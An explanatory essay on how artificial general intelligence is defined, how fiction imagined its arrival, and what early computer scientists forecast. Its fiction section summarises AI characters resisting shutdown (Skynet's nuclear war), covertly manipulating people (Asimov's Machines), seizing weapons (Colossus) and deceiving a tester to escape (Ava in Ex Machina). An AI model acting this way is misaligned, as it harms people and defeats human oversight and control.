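# The arrival of artificial general intelligence: how it was imagined, and how it would be recognised

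## What does "artificial general intelligence" mean?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can do most or all of the intellectual tasks people can do. Novelists, computer scientists and, more recently, company executives have been awaiting such a machine or announcing its arrival for more than 150 years. No exact definition is generally agreed on, but anyone judging whether AGI has arrived needs to know what would count.

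Most AI systems so far have been narrow, meaning that they are built for one kind of task, such as playing chess, and are useless outside it. Superintelligence goes beyond AGI and means an intelligence far above the best humans in nearly every field. The mathematician I. J. Good called this an "ultraintelligent machine" in the 1960s. Older writers and survey researchers often prefer "human-level machine intelligence" for much the same goal as AGI, but they usually define it by the jobs or tasks a machine can do as well as people.

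### Generality and level

Discussions of AGI often conflate how many kinds of task a system can handle with how well it handles them. The science writer George Musser distinguishes the two in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. A pocket calculator is superhuman, but only at arithmetic. The first large language models (AI systems trained to predict text, the basis of chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) were barely articulate, yet a user could ask them for almost anything. If generality alone is enough to count as AGI, then AGI arrived with those early models, and Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, draws that conclusion.

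In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind turned the distinction into a grid with two dimensions, performance and generality. Performance is how a system compares with people at a given task, and generality is the range of tasks at which it reaches a given standard. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) lists the thresholds: a "Competent" system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" at the 90th, a "Virtuoso" at the 99th, and a "Superhuman" one above everybody. A lower level, "Emerging", covers systems about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, counts as a narrow system at the Virtuoso level, while the chatbots of 2024 were general systems at the Emerging level.

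People can use the grid to explain what they disagree about, but it isn't enough to determine where a particular system belongs. Morris and colleagues did not specify which tasks to use, how many tasks make a system general, or how to measure the human standard, as Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* points out. Researchers have since proposed several batteries of tests, but *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) found that they missed parts of human cognition and lacked solid comparisons with human performance.

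### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the term is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland. Gubrud worried that fully automated weapons production would set off an unstable arms race, and he used "advanced artificial general intelligence" for the systems that could run such production without people. He meant systems that rival or surpass the brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can replace a human mind in essentially any industrial or military operation. They did not have to copy the brain or be conscious. He expected real systems to develop in irregular ways, "bypassing human equivalence", and so doubted that they would pass through a stage that matched a human being.

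Few people noticed Gubrud's use of the term. It spread after it was coined again, independently, about five years later. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Ben Goertzel recalls that he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on approaches to powerful, broadly capable AI. Their working title, "Real AI", seemed too controversial, so Goertzel emailed friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love it but liked the other suggestions less. He learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later.

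The obvious alternative was "strong AI", which the futurist Ray Kurzweil was using for nearly the same thing. Goertzel and Pennachin objected that its opposite, "weak AI", was an insulting label for something like Deep Blue, the IBM computer that had beaten the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Their other objection was that philosophers already used "strong AI" for a claim about whether machines can really have minds. "AGI" also had the advantage of recalling the "g factor", the psychologists' term for whatever makes people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others.

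Deep Blue also helps explain why some researchers wanted a new name. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that some researchers thought their colleagues had become absorbed in single tasks such as games and lost sight of the field's first goal, a broadly capable, humanlike machine. Wang (2007), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online introduction to the field that he still updates, dates the drift towards specialised problems to the 1970s and 1980s. He writes that many of the people who took up the new term saw AGI as simply the original AI, with a letter added to distinguish it from the specialised work that had come to be called AI. They held a workshop of about 40 people in 2006, began a regular conference in 2008 and started a journal in 2009.

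Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI research at the time and now teaches ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Germany, remembers the word as "a pejorative". She thinks it arbitrarily split the field into people doing meaningful work and everyone else, whose more limited aims looked frivolous. She adds that many of those aims, including game-playing, later helped advance machine intelligence. Language models partly support her point, because their basic training task, predicting the next word of a text, is very narrow.

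Common definitions of AGI later dropped physical tasks, according to Mitchell, after robots continued to struggle with laundry and doorknobs. The term came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and then the ability to do whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. Gubrud's machine would have had to do more, since it was supposed to be able to run a mine. But Agüera y Arcas told Musser that many people who say "AGI" now mean superintelligence, or something like a soul or consciousness.

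### Three definitions that disagree

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter gathered more than 70 definitions of intelligence in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007) and offered their own: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they gave it a mathematical form. An environment is any situation a computer program could generate that takes in the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. The agent's score is a weighted sum of the total reward it can expect in each environment. Simpler environments count for more, and each extra bit in the shortest program that generates an environment halves its weight. Nobody can calculate this score exactly, and Legg and Hutter conceded that there were practical problems in turning their definition into a usable test. The highest possible score belongs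 to AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter devised and that no real computer could run. The definition does not refer to humans, and it sets no score at which artificial general intelligence would have arrived.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI by comparison with people, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The company's contract with Microsoft reportedly gave the term a financial meaning as well. The charter's definition is harder to apply than it sounds. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that it leaves open which tasks qualify and what "most" means. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) observes that company definitions of this sort could refer to the best person at each task, a person picked at random, or some average of humanity, which are very different standards.

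Surveys of experts mostly ask about human-level or "high-level" machine intelligence, but the definition has changed between surveys. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, in a survey published in 2016, meant a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Later surveys set a far higher bar by asking about unaided machines that accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Small changes in wording can also change the answers a lot. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, cites survey results for two descriptions that most readers would take to mean the same event. Experts put the median arrival of machines that do every task better and more cheaply at 2047, but gave the full automation of labour a 50% chance only by 2116.

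### Effects, inner workings and tests

Definitions also differ in where they send an observer to look for evidence, and on that basis they fall into three kinds.

Some definitions of AGI depend on a system's effect on the world. They include the one in OpenAI's charter and the survey definitions based on professions and labour costs. Evidence that a system meets them would come from workplaces and economic statistics.

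Others define AGI by a system's inner workings. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) argues for this approach, saying that economic value and comparisons with human performance give engineers no idea what to build. Pei Wang's survey of the field includes several such goals, including simulating the structure of the brain and reproducing a full set of cognitive functions. The most extreme view is that a machine without subjective experience only imitates intelligence, however well it performs. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) calls this view "internalist" and sets it aside because no test could prove it wrong.

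The remaining kind of definition is based on behaviour in tests. It includes Alan Turing's 1950 proposal that a machine should pass for a person in conversation, DeepMind's levels and, at least in principle, Legg and Hutter's definition, which depends only on how well the agent performs. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, defines AGI as matching or exceeding the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They use a standard psychological theory that divides human cognition into broad abilities, and adapt psychologists' tests for ten of them, including reasoning, memory and perception. They leave out physical skills, and say the result does not predict how much work machines will take over.

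GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI released in 2023, shows how a system can satisfy one kind of definition of AGI and fail another. In a passage that Wang reproduces, OpenAI described it as performing at human level on various professional and academic benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with scoring rules) while being less capable than people in many real-world situations. Someone who defined AGI as human-level scores on such tests could have concluded that it had arrived. But GPT-4 fell far short of the definition in OpenAI's own charter, and a critic who cares about a system's inner workings would have dismissed the scores. In *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus argue that language models produce increasingly sophisticated statistical approximations of intelligence, and that no number of successes on individual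 tasks turns an approximation into intelligence.

Aguilera Briones carried out the same exercise more systematically. He took the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and judged it against five families of definition using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim held only under definitions based on task performance. It did not hold under DeepMind's levels, the Hendrycks tests or François Chollet's definition, which is based on how efficiently a system picks up new skills. On the Hendrycks tests, the systems had a "jagged" profile, strong where knowledge was dense and badly deficient in storing long-term memories. He could not reach a verdict under the economic definitions because there was too little evidence about how much labour the systems had replaced. The individual verdicts should not carry much weight, because he chose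 the definitions and did all the scoring himself, and the models of 2026 are much stronger than the ones he considered. The disagreement between definitions is harder to dismiss. Three of the definitions that disagreed rely on tests, so agreeing that tests are the right kind of evidence would not have settled the argument.

### Is there such a thing as general intelligence?

Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks the whole dispute rests on a mistake. "There's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural," she told Scientific American, which also reports that she called AGI little more than "a very good marketing slogan". She draws on the study of young children, who learn quickly and flexibly and make many new connections, but whose rapidly changing minds also make them poor long-term planners. Santa Fe Institute's *Transmission Versus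 Truth* (2025), the notice for one of her lectures, extends the argument over a lifetime: childhood suits exploration, adulthood suits gathering resources, and old age suits caring for others and passing on culture. Each stage calls for motives and mental capacities that are in tension with those of the others. If she is right, intelligence is not a single quantity that adults have more of than children, so there is no single amount of it for a machine to reach.

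Others reach a similar conclusion for different reasons. Gary Lupyan, a cognitive neuroscientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, disputes the g factor itself and thinks IQ tests reflect what a culture happens to value at the time. The "G" in AGI came partly from that g, though *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) finds that AI researchers have mostly argued about general intelligence without consulting psychologists' work on it. Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the AI researcher Yann LeCun, argue that evolution made humans specialists. They say Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only compared with other humans, who are bad at it, and that people think of themselves as general because they cannot perceive their own blind spots.

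Wang and Goertzel answered this kind of objection as early as 2007. They wrote that no AGI researcher was proposing a machine that solves every problem, but rather one with "the potential to solve any problem in any domain, given proper experience". Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied similarly to LeCun's camp in 2025, arguing that the human brain is general in the sense that it could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues respond that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that within real limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

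That response seems right, but it doesn't refute the idea of AGI. Goertzel grants that no real intelligence will be totally general, and claims only that some systems are more general than others. A person is more general than a calculator, even if human abilities involve trade-offs. Gopnik's point is a stronger objection to "human level", the threshold most definitions use. If human intelligence consists of abilities that trade off against one another, a machine may overtake people at some of them long before others, and the date it reaches human level will depend on which abilities people choose to count.

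## How did fiction picture the arrival of thinking machines?

Writers of fiction rarely define general intelligence, but they have to decide how their characters find out that a machine has it. In some stories the machines advance so gradually that hardly anyone notices, an idea that dates from 1863. In the better-known versions the arrival is sudden, as when a company puts the machines on sale, an engineer closes a switch, a network becomes conscious by accident, or somebody runs a test.

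The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* traces intelligent machines back to Homer's *Iliad*, where the god Hephaestus has golden attendants with intelligence in their hearts. Medieval rumour credited the scholar Roger Bacon with a bronze head that could answer any question. These were one-off marvels, but the idea that machines could overtake people depended on imagining them improving from one generation to the next, and Charles Darwin's theory of evolution supplied a model.

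### Arrivals that few people notice

Samuel Butler, later a well-known novelist, was farming sheep in New Zealand when he wrote *Darwin Among the Machines*. The Press, a Christchurch newspaper, printed it as a letter on 13 June 1863, less than four years after Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* was published. Butler argued that people were building their own successors as the dominant creatures on earth. He thought machines evolved much as animals do, except that usefulness to people took the place of natural selection. People kept adding to the machines' "self-regulating, self-acting power", which he said would be to them what intellect had been to humans. Humans would be domesticated like horses and dogs, and probably better off, because the machines would still need them to make repairs and build new machines.

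In Butler's letter, machines take over gradually, with no particular day marking the change. He saw more people tending machines all the time and called the outcome "simply a question of time". He ends by urging readers to destroy every machine at once, and adds that if they find this impossible, their servitude has already begun. By that standard, machines have taken over once people cannot do without them, even if no single machine is especially clever. The tone is playful, and it is hard to tell how seriously Butler meant it.

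In a later preface to *Erewhon*, Butler described the letter as the first part of the novel he wrote. The people of *Erewhon* (1872) have given up advanced machinery under the influence of a treatise called "The Book of the Machines", which argues that nobody could point to the beginning of machine consciousness. Humans descend from things that had no consciousness, so its absence in present machines doesn't guarantee that future ones will lack it. The treatise also argues that there is no obvious line between conscious and mechanical behaviour. It describes a plant that closes its petals only on food, and a potato that sends its shoots towards the light of a cellar window. If these actions are purely mechanical, then perhaps much of what people do is too.

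The treatise warns about how quickly machines are changing, rather than about any existing machine, and urges people to stop them while they still can. The Erewhonians eventually destroy everything invented in the previous 271 years, a cut-off they settle on after years of wrangling over whether to spare a type of mangle that washerwomen use. The joke follows from the treatise's argument, because if machines have no natural threshold to cross, any line people draw will be a compromise.

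Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) is set well after thinking machines have arrived. Four great computers, called the Machines, guide the economies of the world's four regions. Their calculations should be perfect, yet small things keep going wrong, such as a surplus of steel and a canal that falls behind schedule. The head of the world government suspects that members of an anti-Machine society are ignoring instructions. Susan Calvin, a robot psychologist, works out that the Machines have allowed for the disobedience and are using the minor failures to ease those members out of influential jobs. The Machines are protecting themselves because they have concluded that humanity needs them. She and the head of government thus learn from anomalies in production figures that humans no longer control their own future, which Calvin thinks is good news.

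E. M. Forster had already written a bleaker version in "The Machine Stops" (1909), where people live inside a vast automatic system and come to worship it. They realise how much they depend on it only when it breaks down.

In Robert Heinlein's novel *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966), the authority that runs a lunar penal colony keeps adding hardware to its main computer until the machine has more connections than a human brain and suddenly wakes up. Only Manuel, a technician who comes to fix its faults, realises. He can tell from its sense of humour, because it has issued a pay cheque for an absurdly large sum as a joke. He keeps the discovery to himself until he joins a group of revolutionaries. Everyone else on the Moon goes on using the computer for payroll and telephones without seeing any change.

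### Arrivals as a product

The Czech playwright Karel Čapek introduced the word "robot" in *R.U.R.* (1920). His robots are artificial workers, made of something like flesh, that an island factory sells all over the world. When the play opens, they have been on sale for some time, and buyers see them as cheap labour. Helena Glory, who has come to campaign for their rights, refuses to believe that the manager's secretary is a robot, and then takes the human directors for robots. The machines can already pass for people, at least to Helena, but this makes no difference to the people at the factory, because they are all sure that robots have no soul.

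About ten years later, after one of the company's scientists has made some robots more like humans at Helena's request, the robots rise up and kill everyone except one builder. People recognise the importance of the revolt, but the technical achievement came many years earlier, when the world took it for a business success.

In Spike Jonze's film *Her* (2013), a company advertises an operating system that is also a consciousness. Theodore, a lonely man who writes other people's letters for a living, installs it in a few minutes and falls in love with it. The advertising makes the arrival public, but few people in the film treat it as a turning point in history. Theodore's friends soon accept Samantha, as the system names herself, as his girlfriend. He later learns that she is talking to 8,316 other people at the same time and is in love with 641 of them. While the owners are preoccupied with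 their relationships, the operating systems go from roughly human to far beyond human. In the end they all leave together for somewhere humans can't follow.

### Arrivals with a date

Fredric Brown's "Answer" (1954), a story barely a page long, is the clearest example of a thinking machine that arrives at the flip of a switch. It takes control within perhaps a minute. An engineer joins the computers of ninety-six billion planets into one machine while the universe watches on television. A colleague asks the machine whether there is a God, and it replies that now there is. When the engineer lunges for the switch, a bolt of lightning kills him and fuses the switch shut.

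In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), the arrival happens in stages. The American president hands control of the country's nuclear weapons to a computer, Colossus, and announces to the world what he thinks is a defence system. Colossus then reports that the Soviet Union has a similar machine and asks for a link to it. The two are soon exchanging mathematics that their makers can't follow. When the governments cut the link, the computers fire missiles until they get it back. Charles Forbin, who led the project, understands what he has built when it begins to make demands, some time after the president's announcement.

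In Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the ship's computer, HAL 9000, says as an astronaut disconnects it that it became operational in Urbana, Illinois, on 12 January 1992. (Arthur C. Clarke's novel of the same name has 1997.) The film's date is more like the date a ship enters service than the date of a discovery. Earlier in the film, when HAL has been running for about nine years, a television interviewer asks whether it has real emotions. An astronaut answers that it behaves as if it does but that nobody can truthfully say. The crew have not settled the question, even though they can converse with HAL and lose to it at chess.

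The most famous fictional date for the arrival of a thinking machine is 29 August 1997, when Skynet, the military computer in the *Terminator* films, becomes self-aware. According to *Terminator 2* (1991), Skynet takes over American strategic defence on 4 August, learns at an accelerating rate and becomes self-aware at 2.14 a.m. on the 29th. Its operators panic and try to shut it down, and it starts a nuclear war to stop them. The operators therefore recognise the change almost at once, but everybody else learns of it through the nuclear attack. Even in this story the machine gains power in stages, since the military gives it control of strategic defence more than three weeks before it becomes self-aware.

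Of these four, only "Answer" has people understand what the machine is as soon as it is switched on. In the others, they understand some time later.

### An accident and a test

In Clarke's "Dial F for Frankenstein" (1965), a mind arises in the telephone network without anyone building it. Early on 1 December 1975, just after satellites have linked the world's telephone exchanges into one network, every telephone on earth rings at once. A group of telephone engineers theorise that the network now has so many switches that it has begun to work like a brain, and that the ringing was something like a newborn's cry. As they talk, reports come in of faults in other systems that depend on the network. Everyone has noticed the ringing, but only a few specialists can interpret it, and they do so too late.

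In Alex Garland's film *Ex Machina* (2014), Nathan, the head of a search-engine company, brings a young programmer called Caleb to his remote house to test whether a robot, Ava, is conscious. Alan Turing's test hides the machine from the judge, but Caleb can see from the start that Ava is a machine, and Nathan says he wants to know whether Caleb will believe she is conscious anyway. He is actually testing whether Ava can persuade Caleb to help her escape. She passes within about a week, Nathan dies, and she walks unnoticed into a city.

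The Royal Society's workshops criticised the test in *Ex Machina*, in which Caleb, a man with no relevant expertise, decides whether the female robot Ava has humanlike intelligence. Nathan has picked him because he will find her attractive. The criticism was about gender stereotypes, but it also applies to how the film portrays testing, because Caleb's verdict depends as much on him as on Ava. Her escape is better evidence of her abilities, but nobody who could report it is free to do so.

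| Work | Sign | Who notices | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Darwin among the Machines" (1863) | People cannot give machines up | Hardly anyone | Ages |
| *R.U.R.* (1920) | Human-like workers go on sale; later they revolt | Customers see a product, then everyone sees a war | About ten years from the play's opening to the revolt |
| "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) | Small anomalies in economic figures | Two people | Complete before anyone asks |
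| "Dial F for Frankenstein" (1965) | Every telephone rings | Everyone, though only engineers understand | Hours |
| *Terminator 2* (1991) | The machine resists a shutdown | Its operators, then the world | 25 days from takeover to war |
| *Ex Machina* (2014) | A robot talks its way out | Two men, neither able to tell anyone | About a week |

### Why stories favour a single moment

Gradual change is hard to dramatise, and a machine that slowly becomes indispensable gives an actor little to do. The Royal Society's report says that storytelling favours conflict and that a perfect world makes a dull story. A conflict also needs a moment when it breaks out. The novelist Lois McMaster Bujold told the science magazine Nautilus that the "fiction part" of science fiction rewards maximising drama, which is a different skill from sensible problem solving.

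The slow stories support the point, because they have little plot. One of Butler's is a letter and the other is a treatise inside a novel. "The Evitable Conflict" consists mostly of conversations about industrial output. Heinlein's story of an unnoticed awakening is a full-length adventure, but its plot comes from a lunar war of independence.

Money adds to the effect in film. The Royal Society quotes the director Lana Wachowski's complaint that studios approve films on the basis of past films, and gives this as one reason the *Terminator* series has shaped public ideas of AI since 1984. British newspapers and news sites reuse the Terminator's picture because it is familiar and they are short of time. The novelist Vernor Vinge, whose 1993 essay popularised the idea of a technological singularity, said in a 2012 lecture that once the leading characters are superhumanly intelligent, ordinary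 readers can't understand much of what they do. A writer can avoid this problem by ending the story when the machine is switched on, as Brown did.

Sudden awakenings are common on screen partly because they work well as drama, so their number is poor evidence about what a real arrival would be like. Butler published the slow version 57 years before *R.U.R.*, so it is not a recent correction to the sudden one. The sudden version is older only if one counts Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), whose biological creature opens its eyes on a particular night in November.

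### What scholars found in the stories

The broadest survey of this material is Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal's *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019). They surveyed 300 works, fictional and non-fictional, and sorted the ways in which these imagine AI into four hopes, each with a matching fear:

- People hope for much longer lives, and fear losing their identity in the process.
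- They hope for a life free of work, and fear becoming redundant.
- They hope that machines will fulfil their desires, and fear that humans will then have no use for one another.
- They hope that AI will give them power over others, and fear that it will turn against them.

Whether each hope turns into its matching fear depends on whether people keep control of the machines. *R.U.R.* begins with the hope of a life without work and ends in an uprising, after the factory's owners lose control of the robots they sell. *Her* moves from fulfilled desire towards estrangement. "The Evitable Conflict" fits the pattern less neatly, because people have lost control but Calvin expects them to benefit.

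An analysis of more than 100,000 film subtitles, mentioned in the Royal Society's report, found that control, or the loss of it, was a recurring theme in films about AI. This is useful separate support for Cave and Dihal's categories, which rest on their own reading of the works. But neither study measures how often machines arrive suddenly or slowly. Cave and Dihal classified what people want and fear from intelligent machines, and any of the four fears they identified could come true at either speed.

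Both also largely leave out stories from elsewhere. The Royal Society's project with Cave and Dihal's centre at Cambridge concentrated at first on the English-speaking West. Its report contrasts Western fiction with Japanese fiction, which also tends to give AI a body but more often presents it as a friend or a tool than as a servant or slave. One example is Astro Boy, the friendly robot hero of a comic that ran from 1952 to 1968. The Terminator is the most common symbol of intelligent machines in Britain, whereas in Japan it is Doraemon, a podgy blue robot cat. Doraemon turns up in a schoolboy's desk drawer and joins the household, and his arrival changes little in the wider world.

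These examples suggest that the violent awakening owes something to a particular storytelling tradition, though a few examples can't characterise a whole literature, and some Astro Boy stories have robots in conflict with humans. Cave and Dihal extended the comparison in *Imagining AI* (2023), their edited collection on how different cultures picture intelligent machines.

### Did the stories shape what researchers expected?

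Two prominent researchers advised on the film *2001*, and the influence ran mainly from them to the film. David Stork, who made a documentary about HAL, thinks nobody apart from Kubrick and Clarke did more to shape the film's vision of computing than Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research.

Minsky gave a more modest account in *Advising Stanley Kubrick on 2001*, a 2011 interview with Web of Stories. He recalled that Kubrick first came to ask about computer graphics, but lost interest because human animators did the work better. Kubrick also became curious about AI, though he told Minsky little about the plot. He mainly wanted to know whether computers would speak coherently by 2001. Minsky said he expected their voices to be very good but doubted that they would understand much of what they were saying. In the film, HAL understands language perfectly well and even lip-reads. If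 Minsky remembered the conversation correctly after more than forty years, Kubrick filmed a machine much more capable than the one Minsky had forecast.

The other adviser was I. J. Good, the mathematician who wrote about the "ultraintelligent machine". The Guardian's obituary, *Irving John "Jack" Good*, supposes that his 1965 paper made him the obvious person to consult. According to Virginia Tech's *In Memoriam* (2009), he went to Hollywood briefly in 1967 to advise on science. The film came out the following year, so his advice can't have had long to affect it. He and Minsky left a clearer trace in the novel. According to IEEE Computer Society's *Irving John (Jack) Good*, Clarke explained how HAL can think by having the two men discover, in the 1980s, how to grow artificial brains.

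Good's paper contains some evidence for influence in the other direction, from fiction to research. He argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion". He then remarked that people seldom made this point outside science fiction, and that science fiction is sometimes worth taking seriously. He evidently knew that novelists had already had the idea, but his remark doesn't show that he took it from them, because anyone who thinks about machines designing machines could arrive at it. Broderick (2012) notes that the philosopher David Chalmers, writing on the same idea, acknowledges stories that John W. Campbell published in the 1930s.

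Researchers' own recollections are the most direct evidence available of fiction's influence on them. For *What AI researchers read*, Sarah Dillon and Jennifer Schaffer-Goddard interviewed twenty AI researchers in Britain about their leisure reading. They found that literature played a part in what the researchers chose to study, why they entered the field, how they bonded as a community, how they explained their work, how they thought about ethics, and how they imagined society's future. In *Tell me what you read (or watch) and I will tell you*, Dillon (2022) reports that one interviewee cited Asimov's robot stories as a major reason for wanting to become an expert in cognitive robotics. Another said William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* had made his team think about a cooler interface, though it had not given them their research ideas.

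This is reasonable evidence that fiction affects careers and conversation, but much weaker evidence that it affects expectations about when or how AGI would arrive. When the interviewees discussed possible futures, they mentioned works such as Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which benevolent AIs run a galactic society, and Kim Stanley Robinson's trilogy about settling Mars. A reader could admire these pictures of a society without forming any view about the day AGI arrives. Some researchers used films like *The Terminator* mainly to explain to the public why their own work was nothing like that. The work was described as a pilot study because twenty people recalling their reading can't show what the field as a whole would have believed without it.

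Dillon is also sceptical about the best-known anecdotes, writing that claims of direct influence are rare and often turn out to be apocryphal or less clear than they look. Clarke proposed the communications satellite in a letter to the magazine *Wireless World* in 1945, though people often say he invented it in a story. She does accept one case of direct influence. After reading about a space elevator in Clarke's fiction, Minsky spent six months with scientists at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory trying unsuccessfully to design one.

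Counts of references to science fiction are also weak evidence of what people expected. *Exploring the Referral and Usage of Science Fiction in HCI Literature* (2018) examined 52 relevant papers in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers, and found that ten referred to science fiction in connection with robots, AI or similar topics. Some of the references in the 52 papers are just background, such as a mention of *The Terminator* in a paper about devices that people insert under their skin. An author can cite a film in an introduction without expecting it to come true. One quoted paper has stronger evidence about ordinary people. When researchers asked its participants what they thought of when they heard the term AI, most described watching science fiction films.

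Other writers mostly assume the influence. *Culture in the Code* (2026) says that English-language science fiction of the mid-twentieth century "probably" shaped Silicon Valley's origin stories most, and that inherited stories of obedient and rebellious machines "may explain" why people in the industry now split between predicting extinction and predicting flourishing. That is plausible, but people could also reach either prediction by arguing about the technology. *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction* points out that iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, took its name from Asimov's *I, Robot*. The name shows that the founders knew the book, but not when they expected a robot like Asimov's.

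*The Social Impact of AI and Robot Representations in Science Fiction*, a review of English-language research up to 2025, concludes that the genre's effects are complex and depend heavily on context. The Royal Society's report called for a large survey of how science fiction had influenced AI researchers' careers, research and thinking about society. Dillon was still asking for more research of that kind in 2022.

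## What did the first computer scientists expect, and when?

Some of the first computer scientists forecast when general machine intelligence would arrive, and commentators have quoted their dates against them ever since. Most of the famous forecasts come from Alan Turing, Herbert Simon, I. J. Good and Marvin Minsky. Muehlhauser (2016) traced many of the quotations to their sources for the Open Philanthropy Project, an American grant-making organisation. He concluded that hype about AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that later writers commonly exaggerate some of the best-known examples.

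### Turing's forecast about words

Turing (1950) proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game in which a computer tries to pass for a person in typed conversation. He believed that in about fifty years a computer would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes. He expected it to need a storage capacity of about a billion binary digits (about 125 megabytes), some 6,000 times that of the Manchester computer of the day. Home computers commonly had that much memory by 2000, but nobody had written a program that could play the game as well as he predicted.

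His other forecast was that by the end of the century, usage and educated opinion would have changed enough for people to speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". He wasn't predicting that anyone would answer the original question, which he considered too meaningless to discuss.

If the forecast does come true and people ordinarily speak of machines as thinking, nobody will be able to say when the change happened. Someone could confirm it only by looking back and noticing that the objections had stopped. They had not stopped by 2000, and they still haven't. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, for example, deny that even language models have real intelligence.

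Turing (1951) gave a stronger version of the conversational forecast in *Can digital computers think?*, a talk broadcast on BBC radio on 15 May. He now thought it probable that by the end of the century a machine could answer typed questions so well that listeners would find it "extremely difficult to guess" whether a man was answering. He was much vaguer about machines becoming more intelligent than people. He said that this danger, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within the next millennium, and called it "remote but not astronomically remote".

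Turing was blunter in another talk from the same year, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951). He reasoned that thinking machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by conversing with one another, so at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control", as in Samuel Butler's *Erewhon*. He gave no date. *Irony with a Point* (2023) treats the remark as irony with a serious purpose, and points out that Turing had been talking about intellectuals who feared for their jobs. The remark is also a rare case of a founder of the field taking his picture of the arrival directly from a novel, one in which machines take over gradually.

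In a radio discussion in January 1952, Turing said it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance in the game with no questions barred. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot uses this to argue that it is a myth that he predicted a machine would pass around 2000. She is right that his 1950 forecast was only about fooling some average interrogators for five minutes. But "myth" seems too strong, because in his talk of May 1951 he came very close to predicting a pass by 2000. Either he had an easier test in mind in that talk or he had become more cautious by January.

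### The Dartmouth proposal

*A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (1955) named the field but made no forecast of human-level intelligence. That August, John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon asked for support for ten men to work together for two months the following summer. They started from the conjecture that people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Their topics included language, networks of artificial neurons, abstraction, creativity and machines that improve themselves.

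"A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence" (1955) predicted that a carefully chosen group of ten could make "a significant advance" on one or more of the problems it listed in a summer. This was optimistic, but more modest than the expectation of solving intelligence in a summer that some later accounts attribute to the group. The proposal said that existing computers might be too small and slow to simulate many of the brain's higher functions, but that the main obstacle was "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have". If the main shortage was of ideas, a few good ones might have brought rapid progress.

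According to a report cited by Muehlhauser, McCarthy said fifty years later that the Dartmouth workshop had fallen short of his expectations mainly because AI was harder than he and his colleagues had thought.

### Simon's ten years, and his twenty

On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon gave an after-dinner speech in Pittsburgh to the Operations Research Society of America, whose members used mathematics to improve the running of organisations. He had written it with Allen Newell, his collaborator on some of the first AI programs, and they published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). Simon said that there were already machines in the world "that think, that learn, and that create", and that in the "visible future" machines would be able to handle as wide a range of problems as people had applied their minds to.

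Simon also made predictions for the next ten years, including that a computer would be the world's chess champion and that one would write music in which critics found considerable aesthetic value. When a philosopher asked about the chess prediction, Simon (1998) replied by email that there had been four predictions in all and that they had nothing to do with the Turing test.

Simon and Newell's ten-year timeline applied to chess, music and the other specific achievements. As Muehlhauser points out, their sentence about matching the whole range of human problems has no explicit timeline, though alongside the ten-year predictions it sounds like a matter of decades at most. Readers easily conflate the two kinds of statement. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) remarks on the extreme changes that Simon and Newell expected within about ten years,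 and notes that some sixty years later the world was still some distance from the future they had predicted.

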